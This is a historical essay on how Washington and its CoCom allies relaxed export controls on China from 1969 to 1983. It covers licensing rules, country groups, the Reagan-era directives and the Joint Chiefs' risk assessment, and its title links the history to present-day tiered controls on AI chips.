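# How the West loosened technology controls on China in the 1980s, and what it implies for tiered access to AI chips

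## Export licensing, CoCom and China's position before 1980

Between 1980 and 1989 the United States and its allies let China buy more advanced technology than the Soviet Union could, although both were communist states. Washington saw China as a counterweight to Moscow. It moved China into less restrictive categories of its export regulations, raised the technical limits on sales to China and persuaded the allies to review those sales faster. It stopped loosening the controls after the Chinese army crushed the Beijing protests of June 1989. Since 2022 the United States has again sorted countries by what they may buy, this time for chips used to train and run AI models.

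Most of the goods at issue in the 1980s were dual-use technology, meaning civilian products or know-how that also have military uses. Computers caused the most argument. A computer that processes seismic readings for an oil company can also help engineers design a nuclear warhead.

### How an export license worked

American law treated exporting as a privilege that required a license, and there were two main kinds. A general license was standing permission to export a category of goods without applying. In the late 1970s, general licenses covered 90 to 95 percent of American exports. The rest needed a validated license, which was government permission for a specific export to a specific buyer.

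The kind of license a firm needed depended on the product and the destination. The Department of Commerce published a Commodity Control List of some 200 entries, each giving the destinations that required a validated license. To keep the entries short, the department sorted countries into lettered groups. The groups as of June 1978 are listed below. They exclude Canada because almost no controls applied to it.

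| Country group | Members in June 1978 |
|---|---|
| Q | Romania |
| S | Southern Rhodesia |
| T | Latin America and the Caribbean except Cuba; Greenland |
| V | All countries not in another group, including Western Europe and Japan |
| W | Poland |
| Y | The Soviet Union, most of Eastern Europe, Laos, Mongolia and China |
| Z | North Korea, Vietnam, Cambodia and Cuba |

Suppose that early in 1979 a Minneapolis computer maker agreed to sell a mainframe to a Chinese state oil company for seismic surveys. The firm would look up the machine in the control list, find the letter Y in its entry and apply to Commerce for a validated license. The application would describe the computer, the price, the buyer, any middlemen and the intended use. Officials would check the names against a list of known and suspected violators. Specialists would then assess how advanced the machine was, whether armed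 forces used similar ones and whether China could get a comparable computer from another country. They would also judge the risk of diversion, which meant the computer passing to a user, use or country that the license did not allow.

The Commerce Department decided most applications alone, but those were mainly for exports to non-communist countries. It would consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy about a mainframe going to China. The hardest cases went to an interagency committee that met weekly, discussed about five cases per meeting and had to decide unanimously. If the committee deadlocked, the case could go to cabinet level and finally to the President.

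Even with Washington's approval, the firm could not yet ship, because advanced computers were also on the lists of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Through CoCom, which began work in Paris in January 1950, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed on what not to sell to communist states. It had no founding treaty, and its decisions did not legally bind its members. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of Congress, describes the members' three common lists, which covered munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members disagreed over the industrial list, which included dual-use products.

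A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked the other members for an exception, and a single objection meant refusal. A member could still go ahead by declaring a national interest, which happened about a dozen times in thirty years. For the Minneapolis firm, the State Department would make the request in Paris. Members had eighteen days to answer. If they had not decided by then, the deadline moved back two weeks, and after that a week at a time if the requesting country agreed. A presidential task force found in 1976 that the CoCom stage added 40 days on average to most American cases.

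Outright refusals were rare. The Office of Technology Assessment counted 1,087 requests in 1977, of which members rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. Exporters found the system harsher than the refusals alone would suggest, since another 176 requests were still pending and applicants had withdrawn 44.

If the other members agreed, the firm would get its license and could then ship the computer. The license often came with safeguards, such as visits by the firm's technicians to confirm that the oil company still had the computer and used it for oil. American control continued after delivery, because the law covered re-export, the resale of American goods from one foreign country to another. A French company that had bought an American computer needed a new American license before it could sell the machine to China. The rule also covered foreign products with American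 components. When the British firm John Brown Engineering wanted to sell gas turbines to China in 1971, the British government had to seek a license from Washington, because the turbines used General Electric parts and know-how.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, complained in *Export Controls* (1979) of "delay, uncertainty, and lack of accountability" in American licensing. That September, Congress passed the Export Administration Act of 1979, which remained the basis of American controls through the 1980s. The Act introduced deadlines of 90 days for applications that Commerce handled alone and 150 days for those on which it consulted other departments, with a looser guideline of 210 days where CoCom had to agree (Lee, *1983 Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations*, 1985). It also gave more weight to foreign availability, meaning whether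 a buyer could get the same goods elsewhere.

A 1977 amendment probably mattered more for China. Until then, the law had singled out communist countries as a class. The amendment barred officials from basing policy toward a country solely on whether it was communist. They also had to consider its present and potential relationship with the United States, and whether it was able and willing to prevent the re-export of American goods. This gave the President legal room to treat communist countries differently from one another.

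### The China differential

The communists took power in China in 1949, and in 1950 the United States persuaded CoCom to apply the same controls to China as to the Soviet bloc. Later that year, after China entered the Korean War, Washington made its own controls on China stricter than those on the Soviet bloc. It revoked the licenses it had already granted and required a validated license for every product, strategic or not. American trade with China fell from $191 million in 1950 to $25 million in 1952, according to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957), and was negligible after that.

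*Japan's Postwar Economy* records that in September 1952 the allies created a separate China Committee, ChinCom, whose embargo list was much longer than CoCom's. The gap between the two sets of controls became known as the China differential. It widened in August 1954, when CoCom's members cut the embargo list for the Soviet bloc from about 265 items to 170 but made no matching cut for China.

The allies were working around the stricter rules before they abandoned them. ChinCom had its own procedures for exceptions, and for some goods a government only had to notify the others after the sale. By the CIA's count, exceptions reached $79 million in 1956, and recorded Chinese imports from ChinCom countries rose from $80 million in 1954 to $202 million in 1956. Britain, Japan, France and West Germany pressed hardest for change. Their traders wanted the business, and several governments objected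 in principle to separate treatment for China.

British officials also argued that China could obtain the goods through Eastern Europe if it really needed them, so the differential raised their price without keeping anything important out. They told the Americans they could no longer defend the differential's logic in Parliament, according to the CIA's *British Considerations of the Reduction of East-West Trade Controls*.

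The talks came to a head in May 1957. France proposed phasing out the differential within a year. The United States offered to free many items in return for tighter controls on the rest, then backed a compromise that most members accepted but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected. On 30 May the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. He predicted that most other members would follow (Hansard 1957), and they did. Only the United States kept its stricter rules, which amounted to a complete embargo.

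American analysts did not think China had gained much. The CIA estimated in June 1957 that a return to CoCom's ordinary controls would save China about $35 million a year in freight and in premiums on clandestine purchases, less than a tenth of its recorded imports from the non-communist world. The figure is a forecast, and the agency called its other assumptions uncertain, but it supports the British view that the differential had mainly raised the cost of China's imports.

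### Why the American embargo failed

The same memorandum found that China could already buy "virtually all products produced in the US" from other countries. The embargo therefore denied China very little technology, though the United States kept it for another fourteen years. China did lose the American market for its own goods, such as handicrafts and raw materials, along with money from relatives in the United States. The CIA put the loss at about $75 million a year.

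This weakness grew as Western Europe and Japan recovered from the war. In 1965 the French company Berliet contracted to supply China with 1,035 trucks and the licenses to manufacture them in a Chinese factory. Japan and Britain also built up their trade with China. According to Lee, the controls cost American companies sales and did little for US security, since China bought the same kinds of goods from American allies.

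The argument does not carry over to products where American firms were ahead. Washington had real power over what China could get of these, because it could object in CoCom and refuse re-export licenses. Computers were the main case. In November 1968, when Japan and Britain wanted looser controls on them, the American delegation answered that no computer on CoCom's list should go to China. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) covers this history using archives in several countries. It also describes a second, smaller China differential from the end of the 1960s. CoCom's members simplified licensing for the Soviet Union on 42 items, including computers, but withheld the easier procedure from China in the hope of hindering its nuclear tests.

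The State Department argued in March 1972 that even in computers, the stricter treatment the United States insisted on hurt American companies more than their rivals, because CoCom's limits covered American companies' more sophisticated machines but not simpler foreign ones.

### Nixon's easing

President Richard Nixon began to relax the embargo in June 1969. According to State Department historians, he used trade and travel rules, among other means, to signal to Beijing that he wanted better relations. A paper published by the State Department shows that a committee of under secretaries recommended moving in stages, "in an undramatic fashion", until exports to China were treated the same as exports to the Soviet Union. In June 1971 the White House released a list of 47 categories of goods that companies could sell to China, including farm products, household appliances and cars. The White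 House would consider items of possible strategic value, such as advanced computers and aircraft, case by case.

China took longer to gain parity with the Soviet Union in CoCom. In June 1972 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the departments to seek an end to CoCom's differential treatment of China. If some items still required stricter handling for China, the departments were to apply a "disguised differential", according to a note to the State Department's edition of *National Security Decision Memorandum 170*. In March 1974, according to a decision since released by the CIA, Nixon ordered that American restrictions on computers for China match those on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. A year later, by Gong's account, computers were the only one of the 42 items on which CoCom still treated China worse. Lee dates the end of America's own differential to the Act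 of 1979, but this looks too late, since the regulations of June 1978 already put China in group Y with the Soviet Union.

Equal treatment did not guarantee approval. In 1975 the American firm Burroughs applied to sell China a B-7700 computer, and a cabinet-level board turned it down as too sophisticated. That same year the French subsidiary of Control Data, another American company, applied to sell China a Cyber 172 for offshore oil exploration. The Cyber was about as advanced as the B-7700 but would process only seismic data. The B-7700 had many possible uses, and American officials wanted strict on-site inspections for it, which China would not accept.

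Approval of the Cyber 172 still took seventeen months. France pressed for a decision, and the Commerce Department proposed conditions that Control Data expected China to reject. The company then offered to station a technician with the computer for eighteen months. The Chinese buyer agreed in principle but would not give the technician unrestricted access. Washington approved the sale in October 1976 and withdrew its objection in CoCom. The computer reached China in September 1979, more than four years after the application.

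### The Sino-Soviet split and recognition

Identical controls on China and the Soviet Union had made sense in 1950, when the two were allies and technology sold to one might well have helped the other. By the late 1960s they were enemies. Soviet forces massed along the Chinese border, and Soviet leaders considered striking China's nuclear installations. The split removed much of the reason for applying the same controls to both countries, but Presidents Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter kept them for most of the 1970s because they did not want to endanger détente, the effort to reduce tension with Moscow.

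American exporters had a second handicap. The United States still recognised the government on Taiwan as the government of China, and Beijing preferred to buy from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. In 1973 Chinese leaders chose West German and Japanese steel mills over a cheaper American offer for this reason.

The United States recognised the People's Republic on 1 January 1979. When the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping visited Washington later that month, Carter told him that selling China an advanced computer would be no problem if the Secretary of Commerce certified it as purely civilian, and suggested a long-term lease as a way around the strict controls on sales. Deng found that acceptable. But China remained in group Y of the export regulations, with the Soviet Union, until April 1980, when Commerce moved it to a new group, P, which had no other members.

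## Why Washington treated China more leniently than the Soviet Union

The separate country group of April 1980 was a small step in a larger policy change. Declassified papers from the Carter and Reagan administrations show why American officials had come to think that a stronger China served the United States. They expected it to tie down Soviet forces in Asia. They also thought that access to Western technology would keep China leaning toward the West and help the leaders who were trying to modernise it. And they believed China was too far behind to become a serious military threat for many years.

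### Carter's reviews and the invasion of Afghanistan

Carter ordered a review of China policy on 5 April 1977, according to FAS's *PRM List*, an index of his administration's policy reviews. Under the White House's order, *Presidential Review Memorandum/NSC 24*, the review was to cover broad options toward China, further troop withdrawals from Taiwan, and the transfer of defense-related technology to China. In August Carter ordered a second review, of American technology exports in general. While both were under way, his science adviser, Frank Press, used *Memorandum From the President's Special Adviser for Science and Technology* to propose joint work with China in fields such as energy, space and earthquake prediction, and Carter approved.

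The Carter administration was divided over how closely to cooperate with China. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XIII* describes bureaucratic infighting over China, but attributes much of the impetus for cooperation to shared animosity toward the Soviet Union. In August 1979 the administration promised to seek export credits and lower tariffs for China. In January 1980, weeks after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, it announced it would sell China non-lethal military equipment. The Congressional Research Service (1981) records that Moscow criticized the offers, which also started a debate in Congress about their effect on relations with the Soviet Union.

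Richard Holbrooke, who ran East Asian policy at the State Department, told Secretary of State Cyrus Vance in February 1980 that the invasion of Afghanistan had not caused the change, despite what the timing suggests. In *Technology Transfers and Military Sales to China*, he asked Vance to approve several steps, including the new country group, a list of military equipment that firms could apply to sell, and a CoCom procedure that favoured China over the Soviet bloc. He wrote that these mostly carried out decisions already taken. He expected some Europeans to say that Washington was acting hastily "to stick it to the Russians", but thought that Moscow had already taken the measures into account.

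The details support Holbrooke, though he wanted Vance's approval and so had a reason to play down the novelty. The equipment list left out 13 of the 19 categories of munitions, and the administration still refused to sell weapons. During Defense Secretary Harold Brown's visit to Beijing, the Chinese had handed over a list of items they wanted, apparently for military use. American officials were willing to discuss some of them, including a Honeywell computer of a type already sold to the Soviet Union.

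The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had a clearer effect on U.S. policy toward the Soviet Union than on policy toward China. Washington was trying to tighten controls on Moscow, so even a modest loosening for China led to different treatment of the two countries.

### The council meeting of June 1981

Carter's promises had produced few licenses by the time Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. On 2 June a Chinese diplomat complained to the State Department about three cases. China's health ministry had signed a contract in March 1979 to buy a General Electric body scanner for a Beijing hospital and was still waiting for it. The United Nations had ordered twelve IBM computers for China's census, and Washington had approved one. The third was a Hitachi computer, which the diplomat said every CoCom member except the United States had accepted.

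The National Security Council, the president's cabinet-level forum for foreign and defense policy, took up China two days later. An interagency group had given it options that ranged from keeping existing practice to removing China from CoCom's controls. The group agreed that the United States had a strategic interest in a "secure, friendly and successfully modernizing China" and that the controls should reflect it. The options paper is withheld from the Reagan Library's file on the meeting, *NSC 00012 June 4, 1981 (2)* (1981), so the choices in between are unknown. A memo by James Lilley of the council's staff mentions a "high" and a "low" option. Lilley had favoured the high one but gave it up because the secretaries of state, defense and commerce and the vice president's staff all preferred the low one. He suggested releasing the scanner and the census computers as "a symbolic move upward".

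Secretary of State Alexander Haig argued for leniency on strategic grounds, saying that China tied down a quarter of Soviet forces. This amounted to 52 divisions, up from 46, though not all were at full strength. Haig wanted quick results to show Beijing that the new administration would deliver what Carter had promised.

Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, argued that Beijing resented being put on the same footing as the Soviet Union. Bobby Inman of the CIA said officials had stalled Chinese applications because they feared that each approval would set a precedent for the Soviets. If Washington clearly distinguished between the two countries, he said, this resistance would disappear.

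Reagan approved the change at the meeting. The decision of 6 June described China as "a strategic counterweight to the Soviets and their allies" and allowed it to buy technology at roughly twice the level sold to the Soviet Union before the invasion of Afghanistan. Reagan also agreed to suspend China from the list of countries barred from buying American arms and to consider arms sales case by case.

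Even so, the decision noted that China would be treated less favourably than countries such as India, which had a major military relationship with Moscow. The counterweight argument alone would have favoured China over those countries. Officials were evidently willing to help China against the Soviet Union, but did not yet trust it as much as non-communist states that were closer to Moscow.

### What Directive 11 was for

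The June decision left open which military capabilities the United States wanted China to have. Reagan addressed this on 22 September in National Security Decision Directive 11, the White House's *Munitions/Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* (1981). He told officials to distinguish defensive from offensive capabilities when they considered Chinese requests for arms and military technology.

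If a request would strengthen China's conventional defenses, the United States would consider selling complete weapons, components, technical help and some production technology. If the purpose was less clearly defensive, officials were to look first at components and technical help. They were to avoid significantly improving China's ability to attack or project power abroad, and to minimize risks in the special mission areas, such as nuclear weapons and anti-submarine warfare.

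The directive's distinction fits the counterweight argument, although the directive does not mention the Soviet Union. To hold Soviet divisions on its northern border, China needed to be able to resist an invasion, but not to land troops on Taiwan. Many technologies serve both purposes, however. A better fighter radar helps defend Beijing against Soviet bombers and also helps a Chinese pilot over the Taiwan Strait. The directive handled this by requiring a separate judgment on each case.

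### The choice of April 1983

Two years later the policy had still not satisfied Beijing. Washington had approved more than 97 percent of trade with China by value in 1982, but it had refused some of the items China most wanted. A White House science office report on the findings of an interagency working group ranked technology second only to Taiwan as an irritant in relations. Paul Wolfowitz, who had succeeded Holbrooke and chaired the interagency group on China, attached the report to his memo of 28 April, *Technology Transfer for China* (1983). The memo followed four months of discussion, and the science office wanted a decision before Reagan's science adviser left for Beijing on 7 May.

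No agency wanted to tighten controls or to treat China exactly like most countries outside the Soviet bloc. The agencies agreed that licensing should be faster and that the United States should seek an understanding with China on the handling of technology, perhaps like those it had with Austria and Sweden. Wolfowitz presented the remaining options as three packages.

| Package | Level of technology | Treatment of applications | Country group |
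|---|---|---|---|
| I. Current level | No major change | Existing controls with better administration | No change |
| II. Higher level | Higher in practice, through narrower definitions of the most sensitive areas | Same policy as for friendly, non-allied countries below a "green line"; presumption of denial for a "red line" list; case-by-case review between them, with a presumption of approval | Move from P to V |
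| III. Benchmark | 75 percent of the best technology readily available to the rest of the world | Same policy as for friendly, non-allied countries below the benchmark; above it, approval of items in the special mission areas unless they posed a major risk | P or V |

The first package would have been the easiest politically in Washington, but Chinese leaders would have kept complaining that the United States treated them as an adversary. The third would have brought the largest change, but the working group warned that a fixed percentage would be hard to define and administer, as the two-times rule of 1981 had been, and might create long-term security risks.

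The second package required the president to state clearly that the United States would accept more risk in Chinese cases than before, for the sake of broader security goals. Officials would then have had less reason to treat any possible military use as grounds for refusal.

The working group had also considered replacing national security controls on China with foreign policy controls over the same sensitive fields. The Defense Department would have stayed in the process but lost its statutory veto. The group expected Congress to resist this change more than any other, and Wolfowitz left it out of his packages.

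Wolfowitz wrote that each package had some agency support but did not say which agencies supported which package. He praised a paper by the Commerce Department and credited the White House science office with a valuable contribution, but neither remark shows which package either agency preferred. On 9 June Reagan ordered China's move to group V. The guidelines that followed used green and red lines, so they most closely resembled the second package.

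### The Joint Chiefs' assessment

After it decided to loosen the controls, the administration asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how much risk this involved. Their chairman, General John Vessey, sent the defense secretary an *Assessment of the Risks and Benefits in Technology Transfer to China* in July 1983. The assessment compared Chinese forces under the existing policy with the same forces with much freer access to American technology.

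The Chiefs found that neither policy would appreciably change the balance between China and the Soviet Union over the next two decades. The Soviets would keep improving their forces, and in some fields their lead might widen. China could inflict heavier losses on a Soviet attack, for instance in aircraft, but it could not stop a determined one from succeeding in the air. Even with much better access to technology, China would not see the full improvement in its defenses before the mid-1990s.

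They had several reasons to expect slow progress. China's leaders put military modernisation behind agriculture, industry and science. Its factories struggled to turn new designs into serial production, and the Chiefs cited a modern tank that China's army had wanted for over a decade. The United States had already approved many of the items that would have helped China's ground forces most, but China had not ordered them. The CIA's *Prospects for US Sales of Defense Related Equipment to China* (1981) had likewise judged that austerity ruled out large military purchases for some years.

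The Chiefs were fairly unconcerned about the direct danger to the United States. China had two launchers for missiles that could reach the American mainland and would probably soon have about six. It would pursue nuclear weapons with or without Western help. They thought it unlikely that China could seriously threaten American interests before the turn of the century.

They were more worried about the period from the mid-1990s, when the combined effect of many technologies could pose serious threats to the United States and its allies, especially if China progressed faster than expected. A large inflow of foreign technology might cut China's lag behind the United States in radars, fire control, air-to-air missiles and electronic warfare from more than twenty years to as little as five.

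The Chiefs nevertheless supported giving China access to much more advanced technology. They distinguished between a risk and a threat. In their view, any transfer that improved Chinese forces carried some risk, but the risk was manageable so long as the United States could still defend its interests. A threat existed only when China gained a capability that endangered those interests or the American ability to defend them. Officials had read the earlier instruction to "minimize" risk as a reason to refuse anything with a possible military use. The Chiefs wanted them to keep risk manageable instead.

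They proposed a two-stage test. Officials would first ask whether an application involved the most advanced production methods, the latest military technology, or older technology that the United States shared only with its closest allies. They would refuse anything in the last class outright. They would assess applications in the other two classes against a checklist that included whether the sale helped the global balance, improved relations with China or contributed to a dangerous capability.

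William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, wrote much of this into a memo to the departments, which let officials apply the counterweight argument to individual licenses. For applications between the green and red lines, his grounds for refusal included a security risk not offset by the benefit of "constraining Soviet military resources".

### How well the premises held up

Haig's figure of 52 Soviet divisions on the Chinese border was the most concrete part of the case, and others used similar figures. The Heritage Foundation's *The Limits to U.S.-China Strategic Cooperation* put the number at some 54 and called it one of the most frequently cited benefits to the United States. But the Soviet Union had placed those divisions there because of its quarrel with China, and had added to them while China had little American technology. They were evidence that China's hostility to Moscow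 was useful to Washington, though not that selling China computers would tie down any more Soviet troops.

The Joint Chiefs' findings add to this doubt. If China was too backward to threaten the United States before 2000, it was also too backward to become a much stronger counterweight in the 1980s. The Chiefs described the likely gain against the Soviet Union as marginal. The policy is easier to defend on political grounds, because Moscow had to plan for a China with Western backing, and refusing China technology might have pushed Beijing toward an accommodation with the Soviets. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, warned in a memo quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* for May 1980 that Moscow and Vietnam were trying to split the United States from China. Technology was one of the few things Washington could offer to prevent that.

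The explanation therefore depends mostly on the claim about China's orientation, which the papers support less fully. The interagency group wanted China to modernise successfully. Haig told the council that Deng's hold on power was shaky and that the United States should not contribute to his fall, but he was speaking about arms for Taiwan. The council's minutes contain no detailed explanation of how a computer license would strengthen reformers against their rivals.

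Critics also doubted that concessions made China much more cooperative. *The U.S., China and the Security of Taiwan* (1983) argued that American concessions over Taiwan in August 1982 had neither made Beijing more conciliatory nor reduced its demands. The Joint Chiefs, who favoured the policy, also expected China to keep an independent foreign policy and not to trade away basic interests such as its claim to Taiwan. The science office's report, which Wolfowitz circulated, indicates that China would keep objecting to the remaining technology controls whatever Washington approved.

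The administration replied that it would keep some leverage by keeping the controls. The working group noted that Washington could move China to group V and still "tighten the screws later if needed". Washington could restrict future licenses, but it would have less control over knowledge that China had already absorbed. The Chiefs warned that the effects would become harder to control as China learned to develop technology for itself. They also assumed that China would distribute what it bought according to its own priorities, whatever end user the license named.

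China's future intentions raised the same problem over a longer period. The Chiefs relied on intelligence judgments that China would remain politically stable and unaligned with Moscow into the 1990s. They were less confident about the rest of that decade, when they expected the largest military effects. Clark argued that Washington would have warning, because only a large infusion of the most advanced Western technology could make China dangerous, and an attempt to build that kind of power would show that its intentions had changed and lead to a review of the relationship. This argument is reasonable for weapons that take years to build and are easy to see, but weaker for skills in electronics and manufacturing, which China could acquire for civilian reasons and later use for military ones. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, before most of the expected gains had arrived, which removed the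 original reason for accepting the risk.

Taiwan and other Asian neighbours faced the danger sooner. Taiwan relied on a small air force that was technically better than China's, so each improvement in Chinese fighters made that force a weaker deterrent. The Chiefs concluded that the United States would have to upgrade Taiwan's defences to keep pace, which would cause trouble with Beijing. South Korea had a more immediate worry, because China armed North Korea. The American Pacific commander was concerned about China's delivery of 40 MiG-21 fighters to Pyongyang in the spring of 1982, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1983 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000).

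Continued American support for Taiwan and South Korea partly addressed these worries, as did Directive 11's preference for defensive equipment. In June 1981 Reagan told Haig that arms sales to Taiwan would go ahead and that he should not give the Chinese the impression that Washington was consulting them. But the Chiefs were more reassuring about American forces than about allies. They said openly that Chinese improvements could substantially affect Taiwan and South Korea even before 2000.

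### Strategy and commerce

The record also shows commercial motives. According to Gong, the State Department argued in April 1969 that looser rules would help American firms compete with European and Japanese ones in China. Under Carter, officials considered selling China two communications satellites, with launches and ground stations, for about half a billion dollars. The State Department's *Report of a Policy Review Committee Meeting* shows that they agreed to require China to buy American ground stations instead of European or Japanese ones as a condition of the sale, and to keep the transfer of technology to a minimum. The limit on technology transfer suggests that they were more interested in the sale than in helping China learn to build satellites.

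In the council's discussion of June 1981, nobody made an argument based on export earnings or jobs. Haig spoke of Soviet divisions and Weinberger of Chinese resentment, while Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, mainly wanted rules loose enough to stop Pentagon officials from blocking cases. *Getting China Wrong* quotes a former State Department official who called the motive "overwhelmingly strategic" and said commercial factors played no part. The book also reports that American high-technology exports to China grew thirtyfold by the end of the 1980s.

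The official's denial probably goes too far. Most of the surviving papers come from national security bodies, and anyone who wanted the Pentagon's consent had good reason to argue on security grounds. The Commerce Department's 1983 paper might contain more of the business case, but it is known mainly through Wolfowitz's praise of it. The surviving papers therefore cannot show how much commercial pressure affected how quickly controls were loosened or which products were chosen.

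Only the strategic argument explains why Washington loosened controls on China while trying to tighten them on the Soviet Union. American firms wanted Soviet orders too, so a policy driven by sales would have favoured looser controls on both countries.

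## Moving China from one country group to another, 1980–1983

The Commerce Department could change a country's group by amending its own regulations, without a treaty or a vote in Congress. It did this twice for China. In April 1980 it took China out of the group that included the Soviet Union, and in November 1983 it put China in the same group as Western Europe, Japan and India.

China had already changed country groups once before 1980. When the Commerce Department introduced a new system of country groups in 1965, it put China in Group Z, the most restricted. It moved China to Group Y on 15 February 1972, just before Nixon's trip to Beijing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (1997).

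Country groups applied only to the exports that the Commerce Department licensed. Tariffs, credit, arms sales and aid came under other laws, and Washington had to change China's status under each separately. China received normal tariff treatment on 1 February 1980, and on 2 April Carter allowed the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, to support sales there. But China stayed on the list of communist countries barred from American aid until December 1985, two years after Commerce had moved it into the same country group as Western Europe.

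### Group P, April 1980

China's move from group Y to its own group, P, took effect on 25 April 1980 and changed very little at first. According to Lee (1985), in *The 1983 Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations*, officials kept handling Chinese applications under the system for group Y, with the same reviews by the Defense Department, other agencies and CoCom. Lee considered the move outwardly only symbolic.

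Other accounts give the move more weight. The Congressional Research Service associates group P with reduced restrictions on dual-use exports. Nimmo (1984), in *United States Policy Regarding Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China*, concluded that China stayed at about the same level of restriction but received some preferential treatment. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the loosening came mainly through the guidelines officials used to judge applications. Lee also reports that the Carter administration began to allow exports of civilian goods with possible military uses unless the government could show a reason to refuse.

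Officials could have followed those guidelines with China still in group Y. Moving China to group P mattered more because it later let Commerce write rules for China alone. Had China stayed in the same group as the Soviet Union, any rule that Commerce relaxed for the group would have applied to both countries, and Washington had just halted high-technology sales to Moscow over Afghanistan.

Leaving the shared group did not immediately change how officials thought about Chinese cases. More than a year later, in June 1981, Inman described their continuing fear of setting precedents. The two-times rule was an instruction to licensing officials, and it left China in group P.

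### Group V, November 1983

Reagan ordered the second move in June 1983. Commerce amended the regulations on 23 November, once China had given a written assurance that it would not pass American technology to other countries. The amendment abolished group P.

Lee overstates what membership in group V meant by describing the group as made up of American allies and saying that the amendment gave China the status of a non-communist country. Group V held every country that Commerce had not put in another group, including India, the Arab countries and all of Africa except Libya. It also seems to have already included a communist state, Yugoslavia. The Commerce Department's *PRC Export Licensing Policy* (1983), which Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige sent to the White House in March, lists Yugoslavia with Britain and India in the "Free World" licensing category.

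The immediate effect of moving China to group V depended on the product. Each entry in the control list had a code letter showing which country groups exporters needed a validated license to ship to. Code A covered goods that the CoCom countries controlled jointly, and code B covered goods that the United States controlled alone. Both required a validated license for every group, including V. Code D goods required one for groups Q, S, W, Y and Z, but not for V. The move therefore appears to have let exporters ship code D goods to China under a general license.

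The move made much less difference to sales of the products China most wanted. China's priorities were computers, telecommunications and microelectronics, and the more advanced products in these fields were on CoCom's lists. Firms needed a validated license to sell them to China both before and after the amendment.

Some smaller rules also changed at once. Firms could now return repaired American equipment to Chinese customers on the same terms as for other countries in group V. They could export American parts for repairing Chinese aircraft and ships, which the rules had forbidden, if they documented the type of craft and where the repairs would take place. They could also send China more technical data under a general license, except data about goods that the United States controlled for national security, nuclear non-proliferation or crime control.

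For advanced goods, the larger change again came through licensing policy. Along with the amendment, the administration issued guidelines for seven kinds of product, including computers, oscilloscopes and semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Products below a technical limit fell in a "green zone", and Commerce could approve their sale to China without consulting other agencies.

Nimmo thought the change in the burden of proof was extremely significant. Previously an exporter needed a precedent or guideline that clearly allowed the sale, but after the change an official who opposed a sale on security grounds had to make the case against it.

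### How China differed from the rest of group V

After Washington moved China to group V, CoCom still controlled exports to China, so a product on CoCom's lists needed approval in Paris. The same product could go to India without that approval.

The Defense Department also kept its right to review exports to China. The Export Administration Act of 1979 gave the secretary of defense this right for any country to which the United States controlled exports for national security reasons, and China remained one. The president had to inform Congress if he overruled the secretary.

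The amendment also contained exceptions that applied only to China. Lee went through the regulations license by license, and on most points the rules for China fell between those for the rest of group V and those for the Soviet Union.

| Rule after November 1983 | Other countries in group V | China | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shipments of most strategic goods under a general license | Up to $1,000 | $0 | Not available |
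| Goods carried as personal baggage | General restrictions only | Nothing coded A or M | Nothing coded A, B, C or M |
| Temporary exports | General restrictions only | Nothing coded A or M | Nothing coded A, B or M |
| Qualified general license for repeated shipments | Not available | Not available | Available |
| Extra details in reports on technical data licenses | None | Nature of the transaction | Nature of the transaction, form of payment, whether the price was actual or estimated |

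Code M marked goods whose treatment depended on another entry in the control list.

The first row probably caused exporters the most trouble. Under the general license for small shipments, they did not have to apply if a single shipment was worth less than a set limit. For most strategic goods, the limit was $1,000 for non-communist countries but zero for China. These goods included radars, communications equipment, strategic chemicals and machinery for making engines and aircraft. An American firm could send a $300 radar component to India without applying, but it needed a validated license to send the same component to China.

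Exporters also could not use some licenses designed for regular trade when selling to China. A distribution license let a firm supply an approved foreign distributor or user for a year without applying separately for each sale. It was available for most group V countries but not for China.

The qualified general license, meant for communist countries, also covered a year of shipments to approved buyers for approved uses. Firms could use it for China until the November 1983 amendment, which left it available for other communist countries. Lee saw the change as a sign of China's better standing, because firms could probably ship the same goods there under an ordinary general license. Lee's reading is plausible for goods that no longer needed a validated license. For strategic goods, the change may have made exporting to China harder, since firms lost one license for repeated shipments and could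 not use the other.

### The new test for approval

The amendment also changed how officials were to judge applications for validated licenses. Lee, citing a 1984 law journal article by McKenzie, writes that officials stopped asking whether an export might contribute significantly to China's military potential and instead asked whether there was a significant risk of diversion from China to a country hostile to the United States, such as North Korea.

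The wording of the regulation supports only part of this description. Nimmo and the Congressional Research Service both quote the main passage, which allowed officials to approve exports to military users and for military purposes, as well as goods that might contribute to China's military development. This departed from treating any military benefit to China as a reason for refusal.

But the same passage warned that some exports might require extended review or denial. The particular concern was exports that would make "a direct and significant contribution" in six fields: nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, electronic warfare, anti-submarine warfare, intelligence gathering, power projection and air superiority. All six are about what China's own forces could do, and the passage does not mention diversion. Lee also acknowledges that Commerce would generally refuse goods with direct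 military applications.

A product's contribution to China's military therefore remained a reason to refuse a license, but only if it was direct, significant and in one of the six sensitive fields. Lee's description better fits products that did little for China in those fields, because the main remaining security objection was that China might pass them on.

The change from earlier policy was also less abrupt than Lee's account implies. Under guidelines of May 1982, officials were already supposed to lean toward approving Chinese applications, except where an export posed a major risk to national security. But Baldrige wrote in his March 1983 paper that the guidelines seemed to treat any contribution in the four special mission areas as a major risk, even if the product was below the two-times limit. He added that the Defense Department had in practice ignored the limit in a number of cases.

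Baldrige wanted officials to ask whether an export would help China in one of those areas, but also what China could already do, how much of a threat the improvement would pose and whether China could buy a comparable product elsewhere. The phrase "direct and significant" partly addressed this complaint, because officials now had to judge how much an export would help and how closely it was connected to the military use.

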